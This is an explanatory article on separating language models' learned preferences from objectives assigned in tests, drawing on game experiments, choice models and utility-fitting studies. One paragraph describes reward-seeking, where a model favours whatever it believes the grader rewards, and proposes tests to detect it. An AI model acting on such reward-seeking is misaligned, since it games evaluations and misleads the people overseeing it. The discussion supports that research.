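# Separating AI systems' learned preferences from assigned objectives in controlled behavioural tests

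## What assigned objectives and learned preferences are

An assigned objective is a goal, payoff or cost function that an experimenter gives an AI system for the length of a test. A learned preference is a disposition to favour some outcomes over others that the system acquired in training and brings to the test. The two are hard to tell apart in data because an observer sees only the system's choices, which both can influence. Most of the research concerns language models, which learn to continue text by training on large amounts of it. Developers then train them further to follow instructions. Researchers have borrowed many of their tests from experimental economics, where people play small games for money. The model plays for points instead, and the researchers compare its choices across conditions.

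Researchers disagree about what those comparisons can establish. Some borrow from economics the idea that an experimenter can set the subject's objective under certain conditions, which Vernon Smith laid out. Others fit utilities to a model's choices and treat those utilities as the model's own. Sceptics reply that choices alone cannot single out a preference, or that the preference reflects the prompt rather than the model.

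### A model that cooperates

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses the following points for a repeated version of the game. In this example, a language model plays only once.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | model 3, other 3 | model 0, other 5 |
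| Model defects | model 5, other 0 | model 1, other 1 |

Defecting brings the model more points whatever the other player does, so game theorists call it the dominant action. It gets 5 points rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. The dilemma is that two players who both defect get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating. Now suppose the model reads the table and cooperates.

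Several explanations fit. The model may give the points no weight, since nothing happens to it when the total goes up. It may value the other player's points, or it may have misread the table. It may also be playing a cooperative character.

A model's concern for the other player can be expressed as a weight *a* on the other player's points, with a weight of 1 − *a* on its own. A purely selfish player has *a* = 0, and one that values both players' points equally has *a* = 0.5. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3(1 − *a*) + 3*a* = 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − *a*), so cooperating is better when *a* exceeds 0.4. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 5*a* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *a* exceeds 0.2. When *a* exceeds 0.4, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so the model doesn't face a dilemma.

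When the weight *a* is between 0.2 and 0.4, the model's choice depends on what it expects the other player to do. If it expects the other player to cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 5*a* − 1 − *p* more than defecting, so it should cooperate when *a* is greater than (1 + *p*)/5. With a weight of 0.3, it cooperates if it thinks the other player will probably defect, and defects if it thinks the other player will probably cooperate. An observer therefore cannot work out *a* from the choice without knowing *p*.

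A model's beliefs can also lead it to cooperate without any concern for the other player. Suppose a selfish model thinks the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability *q*, perhaps because both run on similar software. Its expected payoff is then 3*q* from cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from defecting, so cooperating is better once *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning, since the model's choice does not cause the other player's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models reason this way in a one-shot game. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, an older OpenAI system, defected essentially every time. When the prompt included a score for how similar the two players were, six of the nine models never cooperated at 0%, reached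 full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. In their written reasoning, they mostly cited their own payoff and hardly ever mentioned joint welfare.

The same points can lead to opposite choices when only a belief changes. But the calculation probably doesn't fully explain the models' choices. Three of them cooperated even when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable, which gave them no number to calculate with.

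### How far the evidence narrows the explanations

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed six models to maximise their own points in the one-shot game. The recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step first, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. The researchers also had another model search the written reasoning for fifteen kinds of justification, and it almost never found a misunderstanding of the rules. This is weaker evidence against misreading than it seems, because a model that has misread the payoff table will not normally give that as its reason. However, in some cases GPT-4o identified the dominant action and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable", which suggests an explanation other than misreading.

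The cooperative character is easier to manipulate, since an experimenter can write one into the prompt. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) did this with five commercial models over ten rounds in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Their prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise, and included the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". They also multiplied all the penalties by a constant, from 0.01 up to 1,000. This doesn't change the strategic problem, but cooperation rates changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more under the selfish line than under the cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative line.

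A character line changes choices, but not reliably in the direction its wording suggests. The prompts may explain some of the odd results, because the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties and then told the model to maximise a reward. As Han and colleagues point out, the prediction of no change holds only for an agent whose utility consists entirely of the stated penalties and whose choices do not depend on how the numbers look. Their result shows that at least one of these conditions fails, but not which one.

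### Preference, utility and belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". An example is "the model prefers 3 points for each player to 5 for itself and none for the other player". "The model likes points" does not describe a preference in this sense because it doesn't compare two options.

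A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the outcomes an agent prefers get higher numbers. This requires the agent's preferences to be consistent. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, because no three numbers can fit all three preferences. When the outcomes of a choice are certain, only the order of the numbers matters. When they are uncertain, as when the model does not know what the other player will do, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter, though the zero point and the unit remain arbitrary.

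The points in the table are utilities only for a player that wants its own points and nothing else, which is the kind of player game theorists usually assume. Tewolde and colleagues state the assumption openly, saying that the games are really dilemmas only if an agent's utility function captures everything the agent cares about.

Beliefs concern matters of fact, such as what the other player will do, what the table means or whether anyone will count the points. Choices depend on both beliefs and preferences, so a system's behaviour can change without a change in its preferences.

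A stated preference is what the system says it prefers when its answer has no consequences. A revealed preference is one that a researcher infers from the system's choices. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938, when he proposed to "start anew" and define preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists now seem to understand preferences as psychological instead. By Samuelson's definition, a model that chooses to cooperate prefers to cooperate, and there is nothing further to find out. But if the preference is a psychological state behind the choice, the rival explanations for the model's cooperation remain possible.

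Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) take a position between these in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one kind of thing over another, which lets them leave aside whether a model feels anything. But they count a choice as revealing a preference only if the model then has to carry out the task it picked, and they reject an earlier study's claim to have measured revealed preferences because its choices were hypothetical. Choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma whose points exist only in the prompt would seem to be hypothetical too.

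### The logistic choice rule

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can cooperate on one run and defect on the next. Researchers therefore repeat the trial and analyse the frequencies with a random-utility model, a statistical model in which the better option wins more often but not always. The commonest is the logistic choice rule. For two options A and B with utilities *U*(A) and *U*(B),

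log [*P*(A) / *P*(B)] = *β* × (*U*(A) − *U*(B))

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A over B. The precision parameter *β* sets how closely choices follow utilities. When *β* is zero, the agent is equally likely to choose either option, and as *β* grows, it almost always chooses the option with higher utility.

In the game, a selfish model that expects the other player to cooperate gets 2 points less from cooperating than from defecting. Under the rule with *β* = 1, it will still cooperate in about 12% of trials, and in about 27% if it expects the other player to defect. One cooperative answer is therefore compatible with complete selfishness. If the rule holds and the model treats the other player's choice as independent of its own, ninety out of a hundred are not, because no positive value of *β* raises a selfish player's probability of cooperating above one half. A rate near one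 half, like GPT-4o's, is the least informative, because it fits a model that is indifferent between the options and a model with strong preferences and a *β* close to zero equally well.

Choice frequencies also determine only the product of *β* and the utility difference. Doubling every utility and halving *β* leaves each probability unchanged, so researchers must set the scale by convention. Wang and colleagues report utilities in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A gap of 600 points means odds of about 32 to 1, or a 97% chance that the model picks the preferred option.

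The rule offers one innocent explanation for why payoff size might matter in the experiment by Han and colleagues. If *β* stays fixed, multiplying every penalty by ten also multiplies the log-odds by ten, so choices become more decisive. In this simple form of the rule, however, larger penalties can only strengthen an existing tendency and cannot reverse the effect of a persona line.

### Three ways of assigning an objective

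The simplest way to assign an objective is to state it in the prompt. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical case. The prompt calls the two actions Blue and Yellow to avoid suggesting a familiar game, lists the points, and tells the model to choose only "to maximize your total points over all rounds". The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the objective lasts only until the conversation ends.

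Some experimenters tell the model the points but give it no goal, so it has to supply one. Affonso (2026) used such a prompt in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, with the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 points over ten rounds. Cooperation rates across 25 models ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These two rates are not strictly comparable, because Affonso tested the largest models only against fixed strategies, with one trial per pairing, while the smaller ones also played each other.

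The last round is more informative because nobody can punish a defection there. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time. Affonso interprets this as the models valuing cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may simply not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. Tewolde and colleagues found near-universal defection, but the difference can't be attributed to the instruction to maximise points alone, because their baseline game also had a single round.

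An experimenter can also assign an objective by rewarding it in training. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A similar method is to train the model on worked examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) computed the best moves for a selfish player and for a moral player, which also considers what it would get if its opponent acted as it does, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the worked solutions.

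Unlike a prompt, training changes a model's weights, and those changes remain after the scoring stops. If developers reward a model for high joint scores and a second team later has it play the Prisoner's Dilemma with no goal in the prompt, the model may well keep cooperating. The second team would then be observing a learned preference for high joint scores, which had been an assigned objective during training.

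Training may not give a model the preference its assigned objective describes. Training on joint scores could produce a model that favours high joint scores, one that picks whichever option the prompt calls cooperation, or one that does whatever it infers the grader wants. All three score equally well as long as cooperation earns the reward. Some learned preferences also do not come from an assigned objective. Wang and colleagues found that models favour questions where an answer can be very helpful and avoid those with a high risk of harm, much as their developers intended. The models also avoided work from the real estate sector, for which the researchers see no obvious cause in training.

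The least direct method is to change what the model believes the grader rewards. The experimenter sets no goal, but tells the model, in the prompt or through documents in further training, that graders of this task give high marks for cooperation. In the terms used above, this changes a belief but not the utilities. It will change the model's choices only if the model already gives some weight to the grader's approval, a disposition researchers call reward-seeking. If a model cooperates after one such message and defects after the opposite one, that is some evidence of reward-seeking. The evidence is imperfect because the model may also take a remark about grading as a hint about what the user wants, and follow it like any other instruction.

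## The view that experimenters can set the objective themselves

Experimental economists rarely know what their subjects want. Some people come to the laboratory for the money and others hope to beat the other players. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, started from the premise that the behaviour of suitably motivated people in a laboratory can help to test theories of the wider economy, and he supplied the motivation himself. An experimenter might promise a buyer $5 for every token she brings back. The token has no other use, but a buyer who gets one for $3 keeps $2, so she has a reason to want it, and the experimenter knows how much it is worth to her. Economists call this an induced value. Knowing these values, they can calculate what a trader who wants only money would do and compare it with what people do.

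The method appeals to researchers who test AI systems because they don't have to find out first what a model already favours. They can state an objective, check that the model follows it, and then change one number. A language model is in some ways a better subject than a person because it doesn't get tired or richer during the session, and the experimenter can run the same prompt thousands of times without the model remembering earlier trials. If the model responds to points, the experimenter can also use them as a unit of measurement, by testing how many it takes before the model chooses something it otherwise avoids.

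### Smith's four conditions

Smith's *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982) sets out the conditions under which a reward controls what a subject wants. Healy's lecture slides in *ExpEcon Methods* (2026) explain these conditions.

Nonsatiation means that a subject who can choose at no cost between more and less of the reward always takes more. A buyer who can resell the same token for $5 or $6 picks $6. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much the subject likes money, because the action that maximises any increasing function of money also maximises money. As Healy points out, this assumes the subject cares only about their own earnings. It also works only when the rewards carry no risk. Someone who prefers $10 to an even chance of $21 or nothing doesn't maximise expected money, even though they always want more money.

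A model receives nothing for its points, so its choices can satisfy nonsatiation only if training has left it with a tendency to follow instructions about points or to raise whatever score a prompt describes. That tendency may be enough, since people also respond to scores alone. Thomas Rietz, a finance professor, told the University of Iowa that incentives make people's decisions more economically rational even when the incentives are "just a way to keep score". The experimenter can also test for nonsatiation directly by offering a model two options that differ only in points.

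Saliency requires that the reward depend on what the subject does and that the subject understand how. In an auction experiment, a bidder earns the assigned value of the item only by winning it. A fee for showing up isn't salient, because everyone gets it whatever they do. An experimenter can state a salient payoff rule exactly in a prompt and ask the model to work out a few payoffs before the game starts. But the rule then connects actions only to numbers in a text. In training with a grader, the score does change the system, but the model may lack information about how the grader calculates it.

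Dominance requires rewards large enough to outweigh whatever else participants like or dislike about taking part, such as the effort. Market experimenters may therefore pay traders a commission on each transaction, since a deal that earns almost nothing may not be worth the trouble. A prompt can offer a million points as easily as five, but the larger reward helps only if the model gives points some weight.

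Under privacy, subjects see only their own payoffs, so they can't act on envy, generosity or a wish to come first. A buyer in a market experiment, for example, knows her own resale value and nobody else's. A prompt that shows the full Prisoner's Dilemma payoff table breaks this condition. Leaving out the other player's points may not restore privacy, because a model that recognises the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can fill in the rest from memory. Privacy is also unsuitable for testing whether a model cares about other players, because the model has to see what they get.

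### Measuring a dislike in points

Smith wanted rewards to drown out other motives. An experimenter who wants to measure those motives needs smaller rewards, so that both affect the choice. Suppose a model tends to avoid writing insults, and the experimenter offers *k* points for writing one and nothing for a harmless alternative. Under the logistic choice rule,

log [*P*(insult) / *P*(alternative)] = *s* × *k* − *d*

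The slope *s* is the change in log-odds for each extra point, and it measures how strongly the model responds to the assigned points. The intercept, −*d*, is the log-odds when the insult earns no points, so *d* measures the model's existing dislike of the insult.

Suppose the model writes the insult in 20% of trials when doing so earns no points and in 50% when it earns 4 points. At *k* = 0 the log-odds are log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so *d* = 1.39. At *k* = 4 the log-odds are zero, so 4*s* = 1.39 and *s* = 0.35. A reward of *d*/*s* = 4 points therefore offsets the dislike and leaves the model indifferent. A straight line fits any two conditions, so the experimenter must try other rewards to test the rule, which predicts 33% at 2 points and 80% at 8. The line will bend if, for example, larger stakes make the model's choices more consistent. The same design works with a stipulated pain penalty in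 place of the insult.

Dividing *d* by *s* also removes the precision parameter *β*. If each point has utility *w* for the model and the insult has disutility *c*, then *s* = *βw* and *d* = *βc*, so *d*/*s* = *c*/*w* whatever the value of *β*. However, the ratio is measured in points, and a point may matter more to one model than to another. Suppose a second model has *d* = 1.39 and *s* = 0.17, so that its dislike is worth 8 points. Two explanations would predict identical choices. The second model may dislike insults as much as the first and care half as much about points, or it may care as much about points, dislike insults twice as much, and choose with half the precision.

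### What else the intercept contains

Anything that has the same effect at every payment cancels out when the experimenter compares payments, so it shifts the intercept but doesn't distort the slope. For example, if a model favours whichever option comes first or has the letter A, an experimenter who always lists the insult first will underestimate how much the model dislikes it.

Suppose listing an option first adds 0.5 to its log-odds and listing it second subtracts 0.5. If the insult always comes first, the intercept is −0.89 instead of −1.39, and the dislike appears to be worth 2.6 points instead of 4. Randomising the order solves most of the problem, because the two effects cancel when the experimenter averages the log-odds. Pooling the raw choices is slightly less accurate and gives *d* = 1.31, so fitting a separate term for position is better. Randomly swapping the labels deals with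 a preference for a letter in the same way.

Randomisation can't remove influences that come with the content of an option. The model may predict that the user will disapprove of insults, or it may have misinterpreted the request, and either will lower the rate at which it chooses the insult, wherever that option appears. The slope, *s*, also picks up any influence that grows with the number of points offered. If a model treats a larger offer as evidence that the user wants the insult, *s* will include its response to that evidence.

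### When the reward changes the motive

The separation assumes that the dislike stays the same when the experimenter adds a reward. In people it often changes, an effect economists call motivation crowding. In a field experiment, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had day-care centres in Israel fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and their number didn't fall back when the centres dropped the fine. The usual interpretation is that parents had felt obliged to the teachers to come on time, and the fine led them to see the extra care as a service they could buy.

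An offer of points could change a model's motives too, for instance by making a request for insults look like an attempt at manipulation. Suppose that any offer, however small, raises *d* from 1.39 to 2.08 while the true slope stays at 0.35. The model writes the insult in 20% of trials when offered no points and in 33% when offered 4. An experimenter who draws a line through those two results gets a slope of 0.17 and a dislike worth 8 points, when the dislike was actually worth 4 points without an offer and 6 with one.

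Testing several positive point offers would expose this jump. The model would write the insult in 67% of trials for 8 points, and the results at 4 and 8 points give the correct slope. Crowding that grows in proportion to the number of points offered is harder to detect. If each point adds 0.1 to the dislike, the results still lie on a straight line, but with a slope of 0.25 instead of 0.35. The choices alone can't show whether the model cares less about points or dislikes the task more when it is offered points.

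### Experiments that vary the payoff

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested whether an offer of money improves a model's work. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure effort in people, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a grid. They offered $0.50 per correct answer in some prompts and stated in others that there was no pay. In half of each kind, they also told the model that it was a human participant in an academic study. Each model did each task 20 times under each prompt.

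| | No pay | $0.50 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 68.1% correct | 68.6% correct |
| "You are a human participant" | 68.6% correct | 68.6% correct |

A control prompt that mentioned neither pay nor a human participant produced 68.5%. For the standard prompt, the estimated effect of pay was 0.045 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.07, so the average effect could be small but not large. Pay had a positive effect for some models and tasks and a negative effect for others, without a pattern. Several of the published p-values are greater than 1, which is impossible, but the averages show the same lack of an effect.

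Belotti and colleagues conclude that a model has no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed computation. This is too strong for reasoning models, which can write more or less before they answer. The experiment also gave the models little opportunity to try harder. Every prompt already asked for answers "as accurately as possible", and the researchers set reasoning effort to high where they could and limited each response to 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. On addition, the models already scored 100%. The result is good evidence that a promise of money adds nothing to an instruction to be accurate. It is weak evidence about whether points would lead a model to do something it tends to avoid, because the money and the instruction both encouraged accuracy.

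In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs can conflict with a model's other tendencies. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten-round games in English and Vietnamese. Players received a penalty of 2 each if both cooperated and 6 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player received no penalty and the other received 10. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude showed no consistent pattern.

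The intercept helps to explain how scaling could change a model's behaviour so much. Scaling changes only the payoff part of the log-odds and leaves *d* unchanged. In the insult example, a 4-point offer produces the insult in 50% of trials. At a tenth of the scale, the rate drops to 22%, close to the unpaid rate, and at ten times the scale it is almost 100%. Larger stakes can therefore reverse a tendency that comes from a prior dislike, which they could not do under the rule without an intercept. But scaling can move two models in opposite directions only if the payoffs themselves favour different choices for each model. That could happen if Mistral Large mostly considered the current round, where defecting always brings a smaller penalty, while GPT-4o expected cooperation to save more over ten rounds.

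The experiment can't establish this, because it changed more than the stakes. Each player also had a cooperative or selfish personality, and defection was always "Option A", so a preference for that label would look like a preference for defecting. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude misread the smallest penalties in Vietnamese and tried to maximise them. Their published matrix for that scale also has the two unequal outcomes the wrong way round. If the prompts contained the same mistake, cooperating was the better choice for each player, so there was no dilemma.

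The same researchers ran a three-player public goods game that changes the trade-off itself. Each player either keeps 10 units or contributes them to a pool, which the experimenter multiplies by a factor *r* and divides equally among the players. With *r* at 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, a player who contributes loses 6.3, 3.3 and 0.3 units respectively, after getting back a share of their own contribution. All three models generally contributed more as *r* rose, in both languages.

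This is better evidence that assigned payoffs influence choices, since the experimenters instructed the models to maximise their own payoff and the models contributed more when they lost less by doing so. But the total gain to the group from each contribution also rose, from 1 unit to 19. Either a preference for keeping its own units or a preference for the group doing well would have led a model to contribute more. The experimenter would need to change the player's loss while holding the benefit to the group fixed to tell these preferences apart.

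### Training a model on a chosen utility function

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Wei Lu and colleagues first tested an unmodified GPT-4o. They asked what it would do in each role of a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, where the second player sees the first player's move, and they varied the payoffs. When the first player had cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated in 90% to 100% of trials under all six sets of payoffs. Cooperation rates among human subjects in an earlier experiment ranged from 15% to 50%. Raising the stated value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 did not change GPT-4o's behaviour either.

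Lu and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's answers as insensitivity to payoffs, but a model that responds to payoffs could produce much the same figures if it had a strong baseline tendency to cooperate. When defecting was worth 45 extra points to the second player, 90% of GPT-4o's answers and 15% of people's were cooperative. When it was worth only 5 extra points, the figures were 98% and 50%. Both changes are about 1.7 in log-odds. GPT-4o's figures come from 50 sessions for each set of payoffs, and this close to 100%, a handful of answers can account for the whole difference. The data are therefore compatible both with no response to the points and with a response as strong as people's. Distinguishing between these would have required much larger rewards for defecting.

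They next described the model in the prompt as purely self-interested or as partly moral, without giving it a utility function. It still cooperated at high rates and didn't adjust consistently to the payoffs. They then trained their selfish and moral versions of GPT-4o. The selfish version, which they call rational, had its expected payoff as its utility function. The moral version's function was

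*U* = (1 − *κ*) × (expected payoff) + *κ* × (payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

with *κ* = 0.5, so that the two parts counted equally. In the one-shot game with 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, a player with this function gains 0.5(1 − *p*) by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate with probability *p*. It therefore cooperates unless it is certain that the other player will, in which case it is indifferent.

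Each version learned from 400 worked examples of the sequential game. The examples assumed that opponents cooperate as often as people had in the earlier experiment. In 80% of the examples, the researchers chose payoffs for which the target function implied a different strategy from rival explanations such as altruism or a dislike of inequality. Afterwards they fitted a broader utility function to the models' choices in three games. This function included terms for envy (a dislike of having less than the other player), guilt (a dislike of having more) and the moral weight *κ*.

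| | Rational: target | Rational: estimate | Moral: target | Moral: estimate | Original GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Guilt | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Moral weight *κ* | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Training moved most of the estimates towards their targets, and the moral version came fairly close to its target for *κ*. But much of the original model's apparent guilt remained, and the rational version's moral weight rose from 0.05 to 0.17 when it should have fallen to zero. Lu and colleagues suggest that *κ* is hard to estimate when a player expects others to act much as it does, because the two parts of the function then give nearly the same value. A gap between target and estimate may therefore come from the estimation as well as the training. They treat the estimates as a summary of behaviour and don't claim to have recovered the model's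 internal preferences.

Some of the rational version's choices are harder to explain as estimation errors. It always cooperated as first player, even when a player earned 90 points for defecting alone, 45 if both cooperated, 15 if both defected and 10 for cooperating alone. Given its stated prediction of the other player's behaviour, the expected value was 27.5 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting. The researchers suspect that the cause was their own training examples, many of which had cooperation as the best first move, so the model may have learned to cooperate first without learning the reasoning behind it.

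The problem grew in games outside the training set. In a trust game, where the first player invests and the second either shares the proceeds or keeps them, a selfish second player always keeps them. The rational version shared 55% of the time. It also shared more often when keeping the proceeds earned it 90 points than when it earned 80, the opposite of what its assigned utility function implies. In an ultimatum game, it never accepted an unequal split worth 15 points to it, although rejecting left it with 10.

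In a simulated market with two firms, the trained versions of GPT-4o came closer to their assigned objectives. When the prompt emphasised competition, the rational version set the price that economic theory predicts for self-interested firms, and the moral version went well below it. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, both raised their prices above the competitive level, though less than the original GPT-4o did. Smith's 1982 paper also discusses parallelism, the assumption that laboratory results hold outside the laboratory, which Healy thinks nobody can guarantee. The trained versions kept only some of their assigned preferences when the game changed, and their prices still depended on the prompt.

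## The view that models have preferences their choices reveal

Lu and colleagues could not fully replace GPT-4o's old tendencies with the ones they chose. Other researchers study such tendencies directly by asking a model to choose between outcomes or tasks, without giving it a goal, and looking for a pattern in its answers. If a single ranking explains most of the choices and also predicts choices that were not used to derive it, they conclude that the model had a preference before the test.

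The case for learned preferences begins with consistency, which is hard to explain if a model only repeats opinions from its training text. The people who wrote that text disagree about almost everything, so a model that picked up a different opinion for each question would soon contradict itself. The case is stronger if the model's ranking of options stays the same when the questions are reworded, and if such rankings are clearer in more capable models. It is stronger still if models act on the ranking when the result affects them, and if the ranking includes dislikes that no developer seems to have asked for.

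### Consistency across budgets

Economists use the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to test whether an agent's choices are consistent. An agent that chooses one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another reveals that it likes the chosen bundle at least as much. If the rejected bundle was cheaper, the choice reveals a strict preference, since the agent could have taken the other bundle and had money left over. Under GARP, if an agent's choices rank X at least as high as Y, directly or through a chain of other bundles, the agent must never choose Y when X was cheaper.

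Suppose an agent has 100 points to divide between two accounts. Only one account will pay out, with a 50% chance for each.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Return per point in account A | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Return per point in account B | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Agent's division of points | 20 in A, 80 in B | 80 in A, 20 in B |
| Result | $20 from A or $40 from B | $40 from A or $20 from B |

In round 1, the agent could have bought the round 2 result for 80 points, with 40 points in each account. It spent 100 points on the round 1 result instead, so it must prefer that result. In round 2, it could have bought the round 1 result for 80 points but spent 100 on the round 2 result, which implies the opposite preference. No utility function that increases with money can explain both choices.

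The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious such contradictions are. An economist shrinks every budget by the same factor and counts a rejected bundle as available only if it fits within the smaller budget. The index is the largest factor at which no contradiction remains. In the example, the rejected results would have used 80 of the 100 points, so the index is 0.80, and the agent in effect wasted a fifth of its budget. An index of 1 means some utility function fits all the choices.

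In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave this task to four models, running 100 sessions of 25 rounds per condition. They also ran a version in which the model divided the points between itself and an anonymous stranger.

| Average CCEI | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
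| Self and stranger | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.994 |

People in comparable experiments averaged between 0.86 and 0.98, and simulated agents that divided their points at random scored significantly lower than all four models. In the version with a stranger, the prompt told the models to pick the solutions "that you like most", so they had no assigned objective to pursue consistently.

The researchers then changed the hypothetical stakes. When they removed the payment rule, the only reported change was a drop of 0.004 for GPT-4o in the two-account task. The new prompt also asked the model for what it liked most instead of telling it to maximise its payoff, so the comparison mixes two changes. Multiplying the returns by 10, 100 and 1,000 lowered Qwen's index in the two-account task to 0.93, 0.90 and 0.80, and they report no similar decline for the other models. A preference that depends on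 the size of the stakes can't explain Qwen's decline, because the index compares only rounds from the same session, which all used the same multiplier. Qwen, a small model, more likely made mistakes with the larger numbers.

An agent that always puts 50 points in each account, without looking at the returns, gets a perfect score on the index because this rule happens to maximise the product of the two payoffs. It is plausible that a model would follow such a rule, since GPT-4o consistently gave away half of its money when the same researchers asked it to divide $100 with another player.

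They also told the models to act as characters such as a mathematician, a child or an elderly person. None of the characters changed the index significantly, but they changed the models' choices in 36% of comparisons in a set of economic games. The index measures whether one ranking fits the choices in a session, and a ranking from an assigned character can fit as well as one from training.

### From single choices to utilities

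Budgets work better for studying preferences about money than about things like a kayak or a fall in global poverty. For these, researchers show a model two options at a time and make it pick one, a format called forced choice. They then look for a set of utilities that reproduces the choices.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option one score and applies the logistic choice rule with *β* fixed at 1. Suppose an AI model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C. Adding score differences multiplies the odds, so the odds for A over C should be 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3 to 1, and the AI model should pick A over C about 90% of the time. If it picks A only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results.

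The Thurstone model assumes instead that the utility of each option varies from one occasion to the next around an average *μ*, with a spread *σ*, and that the option with the higher utility on that occasion wins. If the variation follows a bell curve and is independent across options,

*P*(A over B) = Φ[(*μ*A − *μ*B) / √(*σ*A² + *σ*B²)]

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. With equal spreads, the prediction for A over C is 91%, almost the same as before. With unequal spreads it can be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%. It approaches 100% if only B's utility fluctuates, since A is then better than C by a fixed amount. This freedom makes the Thurstone model hard to refute with three options, so the evidence has to come from many overlapping comparisons.

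Like the insult example, forced choices need a separate term for position, and position bias can be very large. In the workplace tasks from Wang and colleagues' *AI Revealed Preferences*, it multiplied Llama 3.3 70B's odds of picking the first option by 257, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards the second. Instead of fitting a term for position, researchers can ask every question in both orders and average the answers. A model that always answers "A" then scores 50% for each option, which looks like indifference.

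Even random choices will produce some set of best-fitting utility scores, so the fit has to be tested. Researchers fit the scores to some of the comparisons and check how often they predict which option the model chose in the rest. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Researchers also count cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model chose at random in every pair, a quarter of all triples would be cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices among three options are cyclic.

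A model can have a ranking and still produce cycles. An agent that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the choice probabilities above (80%, 70% and 90%), will produce a cycle in about 11% of triples if it chooses once between each pair. Cycles can therefore become rarer because a model's preferences have become stronger, even if its ranking is no more orderly.

### Preferences about the state of the world

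Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the Thurstone model to 500 outcomes, which ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 23 AI models according to the main text, but the appendix lists 33. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The answers had no consequences, so these are stated preferences. Because there were almost 125,000 possible pairs, the researchers concentrated on outcomes that had similar estimated utilities or had rarely come up, and they usually asked each question ten times.

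Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had more definite preferences and fewer cycles. In the largest models, less than 1% of triples were cyclic, compared with 25% for random choices. Held-out accuracy also rose with capability. GPT-4o and its smaller version gave similar rankings when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, changed the option labels or placed the questions within software engineering logs. These checks did not change the outcomes being compared, and varying the options systematically is a harder test.

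Mazeika and colleagues think models answer "always A" to express indifference. Their evidence is that averaging over both orders of the options improves held-out accuracy, and that models answer this way mainly when they have no clear preference. Both findings would also follow if the models had a constant bias towards one letter, because averaging cancels such a bias, and the bias determines the answer only when the two utilities are close. The averaged utilities are usable under either explanation, but an averaged 50% isn't by itself evidence that the model weighed the outcomes and found them equal.

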